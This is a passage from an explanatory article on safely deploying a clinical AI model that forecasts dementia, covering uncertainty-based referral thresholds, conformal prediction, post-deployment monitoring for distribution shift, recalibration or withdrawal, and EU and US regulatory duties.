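| Unchanged | 300 |
| 1.34 times as high (the OASIS-3 ratio for the dementia score) | 486 |
| 0.6 times as high (a much healthier case mix) | 85 |

Staff at the second hospital would notice at once that they had too many cases, but staff at the third might be pleased that the model was so confident. The 85 referrals there may be enough if the lower uncertainty estimates reflect easier patients, but most of the errors will go unreviewed if the estimates are lower because the networks extrapolate in similar ways. In the ECG study by Barandas and colleagues, a single threshold rejected almost twice as large a share of recordings from the United States as from China.

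The hospital can control the workload without waiting for outcomes. It calculates the estimates for its own patients and sets the threshold at the 70th percentile, so that 30 per cent exceed it. If it uses 500 patients to set the threshold, the share of later patients referred would usually be within about 4 percentage points of 30 per cent. This adjustment sets the number of referrals but does not ensure that the unreviewed forecasts are accurate.

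To set the uncertainty threshold for referral, the hospital needs a local sample of patients whose outcomes it knows. It can try several thresholds on part of the sample, choose one that keeps the error rate among unreferred patients acceptable, and confirm the choice on the rest. If 350 patients in the confirmation set fall below the threshold and 14 per cent of their forecasts are wrong, the 95 per cent interval for the error rate is about 10 to 18 per cent. The sample must include patients whom the model would not have referred, because the service would otherwise miss errors among them.

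The same sample can correct the width of the forecasts through conformal prediction, a method that sets prediction intervals from past errors. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* describes the procedure for skin lesions, with a calibration set of about 500 cases. For a dementia score, it could work as follows:

1. Divide the size of each local patient's forecast error by the standard deviation that the model predicted for that patient.
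2. Sort the 500 results from smallest to largest.
3. For 90 per cent intervals, take the 451st value.
4. Make each new patient's interval the forecast plus or minus that many standard deviations.

If the 451st value is 2.1, the intervals are about 28 per cent wider than those from a normal distribution with the model's own standard deviations. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* calibrated a model for multiple sclerosis on 720 patients with 5,771 hospital visits, and the model's error rate on test data stayed close to the chosen level.

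The coverage guarantee applies to an average over patients from the same population as the calibration sample. Coverage of 95 per cent among 900 patients of a common type and 45 per cent among 100 of a rare type averages 90 per cent. A calibration sample from the training hospital would not provide the guarantee at a new hospital.

### Is a link between uncertainty and error enough?

Hariharan and colleagues call the link between epistemic uncertainty and error on OASIS-3 "a necessary condition for safe deployment" in new clinical settings. It is not a sufficient one, because a correlation describes how errors are distributed between patients and doesn't measure how many there are. In the example of 1,000 patients, 51 per cent of referred and 14 per cent of unreferred forecasts are wrong, and the correlation between referral and error is 0.39. If those rates rose to 70 and 35 per cent, the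 correlation would fall only to 0.32, but the number of unreviewed errors would increase from 98 to 245.

The correlation also does not distinguish between types of error. Missing a patient who is about to develop dementia may delay care, while wrongly predicting a decline may cause needless distress, and a clinic could reasonably accept more of one than the other. The correlation was found in 300 research volunteers and may not hold at another hospital, where an unrecorded difference in care could make forecasts worse without changing the uncertainty estimates.

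A model can be safe to use even if its epistemic estimate is not linked to its errors. If only 1 per cent of forecasts were wrong, for example, the model might be safe even though no measurement could identify the patients with wrong forecasts. A service could also review every forecast, or refer patients by predicted probability instead of the epistemic estimate. The link is strictly necessary only if the service relies on the epistemic estimate to find errors. Such a service also needs a limit on unreviewed errors, reviewers who can correct the other errors, and a way to notice changes in the unreviewed errors or in the reviewers' ability to correct the others.

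### Monitoring a deployed model

The most direct way to notice a change is to compare forecasts with outcomes. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a performance measure over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. For example, in each batch of 200 outcomes, about 20 should fall outside their 90 per cent intervals, with a standard deviation of about 4. An alarm set at 33 or more would rarely sound by chance, but it would sound for about nine batches in ten if the true rate doubled to 20 per cent.

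*Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* describes such charts as unsuitable for breast cancer detection, because they work best when the truth is known soon after the prediction. It instead compares the distribution of the AI's results with a well-controlled reference distribution. Dementia forecasts take even longer to check, although a clinic can compare the first step of each forecast with the patient's condition after six months. In the meantime, *TRIAGE*, which sets out how to assess clinical AI, recommends tracking predicted risks, confidence and inputs, and revalidating the model periodically on new patients. It also recommends checking subgroups separately, because a stable average can hide a change in one of them.

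Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated changes in a collection of 130,486 retinal photographs to test how quickly a service could detect them from inputs or outputs alone. Their best method was to train a second network to tell the original photographs from the new ones. If it could do so on photographs held back from its training, the two sets differed.

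With 500 photographs for training and 500 for testing, this method detected every simulated shift towards poorer image quality or patients with other eye diseases. A shift to women only was much harder to detect, and the method needed 30,000 training photographs to detect it 79 per cent of the time. A simpler method compared the diagnostic model's predictions in the two sets. It needed no training on new photographs and detected the shift towards other eye diseases with a test sample of only 100, but it was less sensitive to most other changes.

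This study tested photographs and predictions, not estimates of epistemic uncertainty, although Hariharan and colleagues cite it as evidence that changes in a model's uncertainty reveal shifts. An ensemble's average estimate may be a useful addition to these tests, but a service would have to show that it detects changes the tests miss.

Koch and colleagues stress that a shift need not make a model worse. In their results, the model was less accurate at detecting disease that needed referral in patients with other eye diseases than in other patients (90 per cent against 94), but it found more of the cases (82 per cent against 58). Koch and colleagues also set each test to give one false alarm in 20, so a service that ran one test a month would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

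### When to recalibrate or withdraw

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* advises the hospital to look for the cause of an alarm before deciding on a correction. If a software update has changed the units of hippocampal volume, the hospital should suspend forecasts for the affected patients until someone repairs the data feed. Recalibrating the model to the faulty inputs would cause new errors once the feed was repaired.

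Recalibration is appropriate when the forecasts still rank patients well but their level or width is wrong. A hospital might find that decline is half a point faster than predicted in every group, or that all the intervals are too narrow by a similar factor. It can correct either fault with a local labelled sample, without retraining the model. Hariharan and colleagues propose a similar repair for their model's calibration errors in cognitively normal patients.

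If the uncertainty estimate no longer distinguishes correct forecasts from incorrect ones, a new threshold cannot help. The clinic should stop relying on unreviewed forecasts, and withdraw the model altogether if clinicians do no better with it than without it. It should set the limits for both decisions before deployment, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the results. Applying them requires following up a random sample of unreferred patients throughout deployment, because errors found among referred patients cannot be used to estimate errors among the rest.

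### What regulators ask

In the European Union, a manufacturer that sells such a model as a medical device must monitor it. Koch and colleagues explain that Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation requires a post-market surveillance system, which tracks a device's performance and safety throughout its lifetime and identifies any corrective action. If a monitoring test detected a shift, the manufacturer would investigate the cause, update its assessment of benefits and risks, and inform the authorities if it had to correct the device. These duties do not require an epistemic estimate or set an acceptable level of uncertainty. The manufacturer also needs an agreement with the hospital to share patient outcomes, because the hospital's records contain the outcomes needed to check a dementia forecast.

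For the United States, Koch and colleagues point to guiding principles for good machine learning practice and to predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will modify a model after release. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* notes that the Food and Drug Administration's MAUDE database collects reports of adverse events, which do not include changes in the patients who use a device. A hospital that discovered such a covariate shift could not report it there until the shift had harmed someone, and the paper proposes changing the database to accept these reports.

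The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, write that validation under such rules mainly means confirming before deployment that a trained system performs as expected. They argue for a stricter test, external validation, which uses data from institutions that supplied none of the training data. In nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023, they found that only 3.7 per cent of machine learning articles mentioned external validation and 0.3 per cent mentioned quantifying or managing uncertainty. They searched only titles, abstracts and keywords, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

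The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had also delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The surveillance duties in the Medical Device Regulation apply in the meantime.
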